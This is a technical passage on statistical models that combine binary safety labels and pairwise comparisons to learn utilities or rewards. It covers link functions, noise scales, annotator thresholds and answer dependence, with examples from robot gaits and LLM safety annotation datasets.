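Suppose 1,000 items are already ranked by utility and the user labels them without error. The cut between safe and unsafe can fall in 1,001 places, counting both ends. Labeling the middle item rules out about half of these places, and labeling the middle item of the remaining range halves them again. Ten labels are enough to find the cut, and therefore the labels of all 1,000 items, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024, which is more than 1,001.

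Sorting 1,000 items that could be in any order takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, because each answer can at best halve the number of possible orders. Someone who wanted only the labels would do better to ask for all 1,000 labels directly.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) show in *Active classification with comparison queries* that a program can avoid the full sort by using the items' features. They study active learning, in which the program chooses its questions, and assume that an item is positive when $f(x)$, a weighted sum of its features plus a constant, is above zero. The positive items then lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A label shows the sign of $f(x)$, and a comparison shows which of two items has the larger $f$. They also assume that the answers contain no errors.

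With one feature, such as step length, the items lie in order along a line, so the program needs at most $\log_2 n + 2$ labels for $n$ items, and no comparisons. With two features, labels alone may be very inefficient. If $n$ gaits lie on a circle, a straight boundary can cut off any one of them, so even $n-1$ "safe" labels don't determine whether the last gait is safe. Comparisons help because $f$ falls steadily around the circle towards its lowest point, so the program can use them to find that point.

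Kane and colleagues' algorithm for two features works in rounds. It draws 30 undecided items at random and asks for their labels. It then uses at most 30 comparisons to find $q$, the positive item closest to the boundary, and the closest negative item. Next it draws the smallest convex shape that contains the positive items, and takes $p$ and $r$, the corners on either side of $q$. Any item in the cone that opens from $q$ through $p$ and $r$ can be written as

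$$x = q+s(p-q)+t(r-q), \qquad s,t \ge 0,$$

and therefore

$$f(x) = f(q)+s\,\big(f(p)-f(q)\big)+t\,\big(f(r)-f(q)\big) \ge f(q) > 0.$$

The comparisons show that neither bracket is negative, and the label shows that $f(q)$ is positive. The program can therefore mark every item in the cone as positive without querying it, and it does the same on the negative side. With probability at least one half, a round labels half of the remaining items, so the expected number of queries grows only as $\log n$.

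With three or more features, this guarantee no longer holds for every set of items. Kane and colleagues construct $n$ points in three dimensions for which the number of questions must grow in proportion to $n$, even with comparisons. They also give two conditions that rule out such cases:

- If each item's features fit into $B$ bits, about $B\log n$ questions are enough.
- If items have $d$ features, lie within a distance $\rho$ of the origin and stay at least $\gamma$ from the boundary, about $d\log(\rho/\gamma)\log n$ questions are enough.

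Both bounds leave out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The distance $\gamma$ is called the margin, and a margin alone isn't enough if the number of features can grow with the number of items. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible items. A learner that uses only labels may need one for every item, while the bound for labels and comparisons together grows roughly as the square of the number of features.

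These counts don't apply directly to the robots, because the Gaussian-process utilities are curved functions of the gait settings and users make mistakes. The search for a cut is also sensitive to wrong labels. If each of ten labels independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35 per cent.

In *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) extend the method to answers with errors. They assume that a person who misjudges an item will misjudge it the same way every time, so repeating the question doesn't average out the error. The program instead checks answers about one item against answers about others. It uses noisy comparisons to sort a sample approximately, keeps a small set of items whose labels and order are very probably correct, and infers other labels from that set. It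 may leave a small share of items unlabeled. With high probability, all the labels it gives match those of the best possible classifier.

Hopkins and colleagues consider two kinds of noise. Under Massart noise, every answer is right with probability at least a fixed amount above one half. Under the Tsybakov low noise condition, accuracy can fall towards one half as an item gets closer to the boundary, or as the two items being compared get closer in value. The logistic curve fits the Tsybakov condition, since a label at a small distance $|d|$ from the threshold is right with probability about $1/2+|d|/(4c_o)$. The guarantees also depend on how the items are distributed or on a limit on the boundary's complexity.

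Earlier algorithms needed few labels to learn a boundary through the origin when the data were well behaved. Hopkins and colleagues cite a result that comparisons are necessary for the same efficiency when the boundary can lie anywhere, as a safety threshold usually can. They also prove that, for items spread evenly around a circle, no finite number of labels can provide their reliability guarantee, even if every label is correct.

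### Experiments with several kinds of feedback

Wang and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons for the same responses, so their data show how much the two overlap. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs. Removing tasks with wide disagreement or no overall preference left 7,118 pairs.

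Before pairs with no overall preference were removed, the comparisons had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Yet when two responses had the same rating, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases. Safety labels have two categories, while the helpfulness ratings have five, so we would expect safety labels to produce more ties and comparisons to add more information.

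Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model should score the better of two responses higher. "Weighted" means stronger preferences counted more in the loss.

| Training data, in order of use | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Weighted comparisons | 92.7 |
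| Ratings, then plain comparisons | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into weighted comparisons | 92.9 |
| Weighted comparisons, then ratings | 92.2 |

The best combination beat either kind of feedback alone. Converting the ratings into comparisons gave no gain, which suggests that the annotators' own comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked. But plain comparisons, the kind in the combined likelihood, didn't improve on ratings alone. The gain appeared only when the model also used the strength of each preference.

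The lead is also small. Sampling error for one model on this benchmark is about half a point, and Wang and colleagues chose their training settings and final models by benchmark score. When they removed 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the combined model scored 93.3, only 0.3 points above the ratings-only model, whose score may have benefited from the overlap.

RewardBench also can't measure the main thing that ratings add, which is scores that are comparable across prompts. It checks only which response to a prompt scores higher, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave every result unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that developers can filter data with an absolute cut-off on the rating model's scores, but can use the comparison model's scores only to choose among responses to the same prompt. The data contain no unsafe content, so the experiment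 doesn't test safety labels.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used simulated judges to test a wider range of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. Their ten environments included six simulated walking or swimming bodies, a robot-arm task and three driving tasks. For each environment they made five data sets with about 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type, fitted a separate reward model to each type, and trained agents with those models.

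In experiments by Metz and colleagues, other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on ratings or comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Averaging the six models, one for each type of feedback, did as well as the best single type in a simulated running task. In a walking task, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse.

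The experiment provides little evidence about a joint likelihood, because Metz and colleagues combined finished reward models instead of fitting one function to all the answers. Their simulation also derived ratings and comparisons from the same true reward, so the two shared a scale. For some agents, they subtracted a running average from the predicted rewards, which removes the absolute level that a safety label would fix. They also didn't test binary safety labels.

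Safe RLHF comes closer, with an ablation that trains a classifier on safety labels alone. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tests one model on both tasks, classifying responses as safe or unsafe and ordering them by how serious the violation is. Removing parts of the training method showed that added examples that differed in severity produced most of the gain in ordering, but not in classification. Two of the three test sets for ordering used the paper's own procedure for constructing pairs, so the result may not hold for pairs from another source.

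## How should errors in the two kinds of answer be modelled?

Suppose a user mistakenly calls a gait "safe" when it is so unstable that its utility lies well below the safety threshold. How far this one answer moves the fit depends on the choice of link function (the curve that turns a utility gap into a probability) and noise scale.

### Three models of a wrong answer

If each impression of an item carries normally distributed noise, as Thurstone proposed, the probability of preferring one item to another follows the cumulative normal curve, which statisticians call the probit link. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two impressions follows the logistic curve. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), which fits people's judgments of compressed videos, derives its Bradley–Terry model this way.

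A normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.7 stays within about one percentage point of a logistic curve with a noise scale of 1, so the two are hard to tell apart in the middle. In the tails, though, one probability can be many times the other. For a gait six units below the threshold, the logistic curve gives a "safe" label a probability of 0.25 per cent, and the normal curve gives 0.02 per cent.

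A third model allows for slips, such as pressing the wrong button, that have nothing to do with utility. It assumes that a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of answers is random:

$$P(a \text{ safe} \mid r) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(a)-\beta}{c_o}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability of a "safe" label never falls below 5 per cent, however bad the gait is. The table gives the slope of the log-likelihood under each model, which measures how strongly one wrong "safe" label pushes up the gait's utility.

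| Distance below threshold | Logistic | Probit | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.22 | 0.04 |

Under the probit link, the push keeps growing with distance, so the most implausible labels have the most influence. Under the logistic link, it levels off at $1/c_o$. If the model includes random answers, the push falls almost to zero, because a slip becomes the more likely explanation. If the user's other answers put the gait's utility at −4 with a standard deviation of 1, the wrong label raises the most probable utility to −2.79 under the probit link, −3.05 under the logistic link and −3.71 under the random-answer model.

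Li and colleagues say they chose the logistic link because empirical results suggest that heavier-tailed noise improves performance. They give no figures, but the table shows why this could be true of users who sometimes make mistakes. Simpson and Gurevych chose the probit link for convenience. If the posterior over utilities is normal, the probability of a future choice has an exact formula under the probit link but needs a further approximation under the logistic link.

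The random-answer model is common in work on comparisons. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) fit the share of random answers to data, and note that an earlier paper by Christiano and colleagues set it at 0.1 without explaining the choice. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021) reverse a fixed share of their answers. This is the same model, since reversing 5 per cent of answers has the same effect as making 10 per cent random. For ordered labels, *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaced a share of simulated answers with labels drawn with equal probability from four or six categories. Its learning algorithm did not account for the random answers, and it learned more slowly as their share grew.

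The fitting problem is no longer convex once the model allows for random answers. Suppose other answers give a gait an estimated reward of −6, with a standard deviation of 3, and the user calls it safe. With 10 per cent random answers, the posterior has two peaks, near −5.2 and −0.8. The peak near −5.2 corresponds to a mistaken label, and the one near −0.8 to a gait that is better than it seemed. A Laplace approximation describes only the peak that the program finds.

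Leaving slips out also has a drawback, because the noise scale must then be larger to account for them. The logistic model needs a $c_o$ of about 2 instead of 1 to give a 5 per cent chance of a wrong label six units below the threshold. Labels close to the threshold, where most of the information is, then provide only about a quarter as much as they would with a $c_o$ of 1.

### Only ratios can be learned

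If we multiply $r$, $\beta$, $c_p$ and $c_o$ by the same constant, every fraction in the likelihood stays the same, so the probability of every answer does too. We can therefore use the answers to estimate only ratios, such as $(r(a)-\beta)/c_o$ and $c_o/c_p$.

With comparisons alone, we can set $c_p = 1$ without losing anything. Knox and colleagues do this, but point out that the choice matters once the loss includes another term, because rescaling the reward to suit the comparisons would also change that term. Safety labels add such a term. We can still set $c_p = 1$, but the value of $c_o$ is then a substantive assumption about the user.

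That claim is testable in principle. If the user prefers gait A to gait B 88 per cent of the time, the gap between them is $2c_p$. If the user also calls A safe 73 per cent of the time and B safe 50 per cent of the time, the same gap is $c_o$, so $c_o$ must be twice $c_p$. The calculation needs many independent answers of both kinds about the same gaits, and a short session with an exoskeleton won't provide them.

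These ratios also include the prior's standard deviation. If we raise both noise scales without changing the prior, all the answers have less weight relative to the prior. Simpson and Gurevych fix the noise and instead learn the overall spread of the utilities, with a prior on that spread.

The ratio $c_o/c_p$ determines the weight of a label relative to a comparison. An answer that strongly contradicts the current fit pushes with a force of almost $1/c_o$ if it is a label and almost $1/c_p$ if it is a comparison. If $c_o = 2c_p$, two such labels balance one such comparison.

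### A noise scale three times too small

Suppose the correct noise scales are both 1, the threshold is 0 and the prior for gait C is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Earlier answers have firmly established B's utility as 0.5. The user prefers B to C three times, and then labels C "safe" by mistake. The most probable utility for C satisfies

$$r+3\,\sigma(r-0.5)-\frac{1}{c_o}\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{r}{c_o}\right)=0.$$

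With $c_o = 1$, the solution is −0.33, so C is still on the unsafe side. If the program assumes $c_o = 1/3$, the solution is 0.09, and the single wrong label moves C to the safe side despite three comparisons that point the other way. The standard deviation of the estimate also falls from 0.73 to 0.50, and the estimated chance that C is safe rises from 33 to 57 per cent.

Some methods set the balance between the two kinds of answer with an explicit weight. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which ranks language models from comparisons and ordered scores, raises the comparison likelihood to the power $\omega$ and the score likelihood to the power $1-\omega$. Its experiments use $\omega = 0.5$, which gives the two sources equal weight but counts each answer as half an answer, so any prior or penalty has more influence.

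Raising the likelihood to a power and lowering the noise scale have different effects. For a gait exactly at the threshold, cubing the likelihood of a "safe" label and dividing $c_o$ by three both give an upward push of 1.5. For a gait one unit above the threshold, which the user correctly calls safe, cubing the likelihood still gives a push of 0.81, while dividing $c_o$ by three gives only 0.14. A designer who thinks labels are precise should lower $c_o$. Raising the likelihood to a power makes each label count several times, which reflects the designer's priorities rather than how people err.

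### What the choice of threshold implies

Cosner and colleagues set $\beta = 0$ for their four-legged robot. Under their zero-mean prior, this gives every untried controller setting an even chance of being unsafe, so on average about 6,655 of the 13,310 settings in their grid would be unsafe. Because the kernel correlates similar settings, the prior also allows for functions under which nearly all of them are safe, or nearly none.

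If the designer can guess the unsafe share $q$, the matching threshold is

$$\beta = s\,\Phi^{-1}(q),$$

where $s$ is the prior standard deviation and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. With $s = 1$, an unsafe share of 10 per cent gives $\beta = -1.28$, and a share of 80 per cent gives $\beta = 0.84$. Half may be too pessimistic for Cosner and colleagues' robot, since they designed its controller to have some robustness at every positive setting. For a grid of random joint movements, half would be optimistic.

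With more than two categories, the designer also has to choose the spacing between thresholds, and shifting the utilities can't correct an error in that spacing. If the "neutral" band is too wide relative to $c_o$, the program will predict "neutral" too often wherever the bands lie.

### Are labels noisier than comparisons?

Li and colleagues expected labels to be noisier than comparisons because a user has to remember all the earlier gaits to label consistently, whereas a comparison involves only the current gait and the one before it. In their simulations of noisy users, label noise ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 and comparison noise from 0.02 to 0.06, a fivefold difference at both ends of the ranges.

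The argument is plausible for exoskeletons, where the scale is subjective and what a user calls "bad" may depend on the first few gaits they try, but the factor of five was an assumption. After the experiments, Li and colleagues listed high noise in users' labels as a limitation, suggested that experience and the order of the gaits might affect it, and left measuring it to future work. Cosner and colleagues' table of settings lists $\beta$ but neither noise scale, so readers can't tell from it how much weight a label had relative to a comparison.

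The reverse may hold when the user applies a written rule. If the rule is that a robot must stay half a metre from every person, the user only has to check a distance to give a label, but still has to weigh smoothness against speed to choose the better of two walks. The rule also stays the same throughout the session, so the user doesn't need to remember earlier trials.

A written rule doesn't remove all the noise. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, annotators judged whether each text broke a stated rule. A language model had generated the benchmark's labels, and individual annotators' answers matched them 81.6 per cent of the time. Agreement fell to 72.6 per cent for responses written to fall near the rule's boundary, as any of the three noise models would predict. Taking the majority answer for each of these responses raised agreement to 82.7 per cent, so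 much of the disagreement came from errors that differed between annotators.

*SalamahBench* (2026) tests the safety of Arabic language models. Two annotators gave the same safe or unsafe label to 1,236 of 1,440 responses, or 85.8 per cent. If both were equally accurate and made errors independently, each was right about 92 per cent of the time. With three categories, their agreement fell to 78.1 per cent, and their agreement corrected for chance fell from 0.71 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. This fits Li and colleagues' warning that extra categories make labels less reliable. Neither benchmark reports how often people contradict themselves when comparing the same responses, so the two benchmarks don't show which kind of answer is noisier.

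### Fitting the noise for each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to fit the noise separately for each type of feedback. Their rationality level is 1 divided by the noise scale, so a higher level means a more consistent person.

In their main simulations, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the program infers how much each of four colours is worth. The feedback is a demonstrated route, a comparison of two routes, or an emergency stop partway along a route. During calibration, the simulated person gives five answers for each of four known reward functions, and the program picks the rationality level that makes those answers most probable. It then gets five answers about an unknown reward function.

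The fitted noise level worked about as well as the true one, and much better than a default of 1 when the person was noisier than the default implied. Fitting also helped with some systematic errors. When simulated demonstrators were both short-sighted and overly drawn to extreme rewards, the program with the default level lost 37 per cent of the possible improvement over random behaviour, one with a fitted level lost 11 per cent, and one given the exact bias lost 5 per cent. Fitting didn't help when people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because no single noise level describes that error well.

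Overestimating rationality did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality rises. For example, suppose a gait two units below the threshold is labelled "safe". Under the true utility, the probability of that label is 0.34 with a noise scale of 3, 0.12 with a scale of 1, and 0.002 with a scale of one third, which assumes the most rationality, so at that scale a single error nearly rules out the true utility.

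They therefore advise erring towards a lower rationality level. This advice is less reliable for a safety threshold, because their main measure was how well an agent performs with the inferred reward. When they measured the error in the reward values, underestimating rationality did harm too. An agent can find the best route even with distorted values, but deciding which gaits lie above $\beta$ requires accurate ones. In a joint fit, raising $c_o$ alone also gives the comparisons more influence on the result, and they may be wrong as well.

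The user study had seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on the screen. The demonstrations were deliberately made hard, with slippery controls and six time steps a second. The fitted level beat the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which type of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The p-values may overstate the evidence, because there were only 35 trials and those from the same person are probably alike. The study shows that noise can differ greatly between types of feedback, but it didn't include safety labels, so it can't be used to set $c_o$.

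### Fixing the values or estimating them

Both robotics groups fixed the noise scales and thresholds in advance, but a program can estimate them instead. Li and colleagues mention evidence maximisation as one way to do this but say it can require a great deal of computation. The method picks the noise scales that maximise the evidence, which is the probability of the observed answers averaged over all the utilities that the prior allows.

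So few answers also make the noise hard to estimate. In the earlier example of five consistent answers about gaits A, B and C, with unrelated gaits and a prior variance of 1, the evidence is 0.063 if the user never errs and falls towards 0.031 as the noise grows. Evidence maximisation would therefore conclude that the user is perfectly consistent, which is the error that Ghosal and colleagues found most harmful. A prior on the noise scales, or data from earlier users, would prevent this.

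Calibration avoids guessing both the utilities and the noise at once, but it requires a reward function that the user can adopt on request. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. We could ask a user to judge some test walks against a stated speed limit, but that would measure how well they apply a speed limit, and they might apply their own sense of danger much less consistently.

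Newer methods estimate more of the noise from the data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) fits the reward and a variable rationality level together. It has to fix part of the rationality function in advance to distinguish a larger reward from a higher rationality. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, come closest to the combined likelihood. They learn one hidden utility from both comparisons and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, let the two kinds of answer differ in accuracy, and fix one parameter to set the scale. *LEHA-CVQAD* instead assumes that the scale behind ratings is a straight-line function of the scale behind comparisons. It fits the slope and the offset, which serve the same purposes as $c_o/c_p$ and $\beta$.

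*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the rationality level between comparisons according to how reliable each answer is expected to be. In a robot session, $c_o$ could likewise grow as the user tires. But every extra parameter needs data. Metz and colleagues had to choose noise levels for their simulated judges, and they call for studies with people to find realistic values for each type of feedback.

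### When annotators differ

Language-model developers collect answers from many annotators, some more careful than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between inferring the true preference in each comparison, giving reliable annotators more weight, and re-estimating each annotator's reliability from how well their answers fit the inferred preferences. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) tested two models for noisy raters, Crowd-BT and BBQ, on simulated data. At a 99 per cent confidence level, about 1 per cent of the time both models wrongly concluded that items differed, which is the rate expected at that level.

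These methods treat disagreement as error, but annotators may disagree because they want different things. Simpson and Gurevych model each person's utility function as a shared consensus plus personal departures from it. People with similar tastes share departures, so the model can estimate them from only a few answers per person.

With safety labels, annotators can also differ in where they draw the line. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 pairs of prompts and responses as harmful, and the other marked 103. We can model this by giving annotator $j$ a separate threshold as well as a separate noise scale:

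$$P(j \text{ calls } a \text{ safe} \mid r) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(a)-\beta_j}{c_{o,j}}\right).$$

Suppose two annotators have thresholds of −1 and 1, and both have a noise scale of 0.25. For a response with a utility of 0, one says "safe" 98 per cent of the time and the other says "unsafe" 98 per cent of the time. Their pooled labels look like those of one person who is guessing. A program with a single threshold would therefore fit a large $c_o$ and give little weight to their labels, even though each annotator is highly consistent.

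*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* gives each judge a severity parameter, which acts as a personal threshold. Comparisons don't need this parameter, because a judge's strictness cancels out when the same judge considers both items. Developers can therefore pool comparisons from strict and lenient judges more safely than they can pool those judges' labels.

Fitting a separate threshold $\beta_j$ for each annotator corrects the model's fit, but developers still have to choose a single $\beta$ to filter responses. They could use the average of the annotators' thresholds, the strictest of them, or the threshold in a written policy, and these can all give different sets of safe responses. Developers can estimate each $\beta_j$ from the likelihood, but it doesn't determine whose threshold should apply.

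## When are the answers independent, and what happens when they are not?

The combined likelihood treats each answer as separate evidence, even when a strict annotator gives a run of "unsafe" labels. This is correct only if one answer doesn't help to predict another once we know the utilities. Answers can be closely related and still meet this condition. For example, a user who prefers gait A to gait B is more likely to call A safe, because both answers depend on A's utility.

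The product requires this independence among the comparisons, among the labels, and between the two kinds of answer. Cosner and colleagues state all three assumptions and call the last one "conditional independence of the feedback mechanisms". Li and colleagues state "conditional independence of queries" when they write the product for each kind of answer, but they multiply the two products without stating the third assumption.

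Independence between comparisons and labels is the least plausible of the three in these experiments. Cosner and colleagues run a few controller settings on the robot and then ask the user for both kinds of answer about the same runs. Li and colleagues ask for a label after each gait, along with an optional comparison with the previous gait. If a gait feels worse than it is because the user stumbled, the stumble will probably affect both answers.

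### One impression, two answers

Suppose the user forms a single impression of each gait and uses it for every answer. The impressions are $x_A = r(A)+e_A$ and $x_B = r(B)+e_B$, where the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The user calls a gait safe if its impression is above the threshold, and prefers the gait with the higher impression. Let the utilities be $r(A) = 0.5$ and $r(B) = -0.5$, and let the threshold be 0.

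If the user calls A safe and B unsafe, then $x_A > 0 > x_B$, so the user must prefer A. Given these labels, the comparison has probability 1 whatever the utilities are, so it adds no information. But the product still includes a factor for it, $\Phi\big((r(A)-r(B))/\sqrt{2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This factor grows with $r(A)-r(B)$, so it pushes the estimates of $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ further apart.

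A single label also overlaps with the comparison. Taken separately, the probabilities are

$$P(A \text{ safe}) = \Phi(0.5) = 0.691, \qquad P(A \succ B) = \Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.760,$$

and their product is 0.526. To find the true probability of both answers, we can split the cases by the user's impression of B:

- A's impression is above zero and B's is below it with probability 0.691 × 0.691 = 0.478. The user then always prefers A.
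- Both impressions are above zero with probability 0.691 × 0.309 = 0.213. The user then prefers A about 66 per cent of the time, which contributes 0.141.

The second contribution comes from the integral

$$\int_0^\infty \varphi(x-0.5)\,\big[\Phi(x+0.5)-\Phi(0.5)\big]\,dx = 0.141,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The total is 0.619, well above 0.526. Put differently, a user who has called A safe will prefer it to B 90 per cent of the time, not 76.

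Wrongly treating the answers as independent makes the posterior too narrow. If each utility has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, then after the labels "A safe" and "B unsafe", the gap between the utilities has a posterior mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 1.17. Multiplying by the comparison factor raises the mean to 1.46 and lowers the standard deviation to 1.06, although the comparison added no information.

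More data doesn't remove the overconfidence. Suppose the user judges the same two gaits in 100 rounds, each time forming new impressions and giving two labels and one comparison. The table shows the standard error of the estimated gap, ignoring the prior.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.186 |
| Product of labels and comparisons, as the fit reports it | 0.134 |
| Product of labels and comparisons, in reality | 0.173 |
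| Model that includes the shared impressions | 0.173 |

A 95 per cent interval would contain the true gap only about 87 per cent of the time. When the two labels match, the comparison shows which impression was higher, so the comparisons do add 15 per cent to the Fisher information about the gap. In the product, however, they appear to add 91 per cent.

Estimates of the pair's position relative to the threshold are less affected. Comparisons give no information about a shift common to both utilities, so in this symmetric example the reported standard error for their average is correct. The reported standard error for A's own utility is about 10 per cent too small.

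### Dependence within each kind of answer

Two comparisons can also depend on the same impression. In the exoskeleton experiment, a user could compare B with A, the gait before it, and then compare C with B. If the three gaits have equal utilities, multiplying the probabilities of "A over B" and "B over C" gives 1/4. But if the user has one impression of each gait, all six orders are equally likely and only one fits both answers, so the probability is 1/6. The probability that B loses both comparisons is 1/3, not 1/4. Treating the answers as independent therefore counts one bad impression of B as two separate pieces of evidence against it.

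Labels share the user's mood, or an annotator's general leniency. Suppose a user labels 40 gaits whose utilities we know to be exactly at the user's usual threshold, and a tenth of the noise variance comes from a mood that lasts all session. The correlation $\rho$ between any two labels is then only 0.064. The number of independent labels that would locate the usual threshold equally well is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{40}{1+39 \times 0.064} \approx 11.$$

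The effective number of independent safety labels from that session can't exceed about 16, however many the user gives. The user's mood matters when an engineer uses the fitted threshold the next day, but it does no harm if we care only about the threshold during the session, because the mood is then part of what we want to learn. The comparisons remain independent because the user's leniency cancels out of each one.

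The loss in Safe RLHF has a simpler form of dependence, since a response's repeated labels are copies of one judgment.

One answer can also change the next. A user who has just preferred A to B may call A safe partly to stay consistent. This is worse than a shared impression, which leaves the formula for each answer's probability correct on its own. If users adjust their answers, that formula is wrong and the estimates themselves become biased.

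### Must the ranking agree with the labels?

Developers could introduce this bias deliberately, by requiring annotators to rank every safe response as less harmful than every unsafe one. For gaits A and B, suppose the user follows such a rule when the labels differ and forms new impressions when they match. The labels favour A with probability 0.478 and match with probability 0.427, so A wins with probability

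$$0.478 + 0.427 \times 0.760 = 0.803.$$

Without the rule, it would win with probability 0.760. A fit to the comparisons alone would estimate the gap as 1.20 instead of 1, no matter how many comparisons it used.

Dai and colleagues state no such rule. Their annotators first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, then ranked pairs of responses for harmlessness and for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues report that the annotators gave the safety labels independently, so both responses in a pair could be safe or both unsafe, and treated the two rankings as independent criteria. The harmlessness ranking could still have depended on the safety labels. The paper describes a guide for each stage but doesn't reproduce it, so we can't tell whether the ranking and the labels were independent in this data.

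Both guides draw on those for *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset of questions and answers labelled for harm. Its labelling guide tells annotators to judge the answer together with the question, because a good answer can remove the risk in a dangerous question. Annotators who rank harmlessness by the same standard would often reproduce the labels even if no rule required it.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) prints much more of its annotation instructions. These don't require rankings to agree with the safety labels either, but the procedure encourages it. Annotators rank two responses that already carry safety labels from the first stage, along with an analysis by GPT-4, a language model. According to the guidelines, the severity grades for harm can, in theory, guide the ranking. If two responses have the same grade, annotators must still say which is safer unless the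 content is very similar. In the worked examples, a refusal ranks as safer than instructions for an assault, and a plan graded "moderate" ranks as safer than one graded "major". Annotators who learn from these examples would probably hesitate to rank an unsafe response as safer than a safe one.

GPT-4 also creates dependence between annotators. They refine their judgments using its suggested labels and explanations, so if its analysis of a response is wrong, everyone who sees it may repeat the error in both labels and rankings. GPT-4 then does the first quality check, on 20 per cent of the data, but is unlikely to catch mistakes that annotators took from it. People do two further rounds of checks. Ji and colleagues report 82.3 per cent agreement between GPT-4 and crowdworkers, some of which may come from GPT-4's influence on the crowdworkers.

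Developers could test for dependence between labels and comparisons by counting the rounds in which the user labels one gait safe and the other unsafe but prefers the one labelled unsafe, then comparing that count with the number their fitted model predicts. In the example with A at 0.5 and B at −0.5, this contradiction would occur in about 33 per cent of the rounds in which the labels differ if all three answers were independent, and never if they came from shared impressions. Too few contradictions would mean that the answers are dependent, but would not show whether the cause was a shared impression or an agreement rule.

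### Remedies and what they cost

Asking different people for the labels and the comparisons prevents one person's impression from affecting both. This works best when everyone applies the same written standard, but even then people differ. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety 66.5 per cent of the time, so splitting the task would replace some shared error with disagreement between people. Splitting it also wouldn't help if both groups read the same analysis by GPT-4. For an exoskeleton, the wearer has to give both the labels and the comparisons, because the utility is their own. They could give them in separate sessions, but they would have to walk in the same gaits again, and their preferences may change between sessions.

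An annotator effect deals with leniency. It assumes that the annotators' personal thresholds come from a common distribution:

$$\beta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta, \tau^2).$$

The spread $\tau$ controls how much one person's labels can move the common threshold. Estimating $\tau$ requires many annotators who judge some of the same items. Otherwise, the fit can't distinguish a lenient annotator from one who happened to see safer responses. With one user, the same approach requires several sessions. This approach also doesn't correct an error in perceiving one particular gait.

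A shared-error model adds that error as an unknown. Let $e_a$ be the error in the user's impression of gait $a$. With normal noise, and with labels coded as $\ell_m = \pm 1$ as before, the likelihood becomes

$$P(D \mid r) = \int \prod_{k}\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a_{k1})+e_{a_{k1}}-r(a_{k2})-e_{a_{k2}}}{c_p}\right)\prod_{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell_m\big(r(a_m)+e_{a_m}-\beta\big)}{c_o}\right)p(e)\,de.$$

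The answers are independent given the utilities and the errors, so the product is valid inside the integral. The noise scales $c_p$ and $c_o$ now cover only the noise that is new in each answer. This model adds one unknown for every gait the user tries and requires an assumption about how large the errors are. If the user tries each gait only once, $r(a)$ and $e_a$ always appear together as a sum. We can then separate them only through the prior, by assuming that similar gaits have similar utilities and that errors follow no such pattern. Letting the user try some gaits a second time would give direct evidence for separating them.

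Discarding the comparisons in which the labels differ biases the fit, even though a shared impression makes those comparisons redundant. Among rounds in which the user calls both A and B safe, A wins only 66 per cent of the time, because a "safe" label on B means that B made an unusually good impression. Applying the ordinary comparison formula to that figure would give a gap of 0.59 instead of 1.

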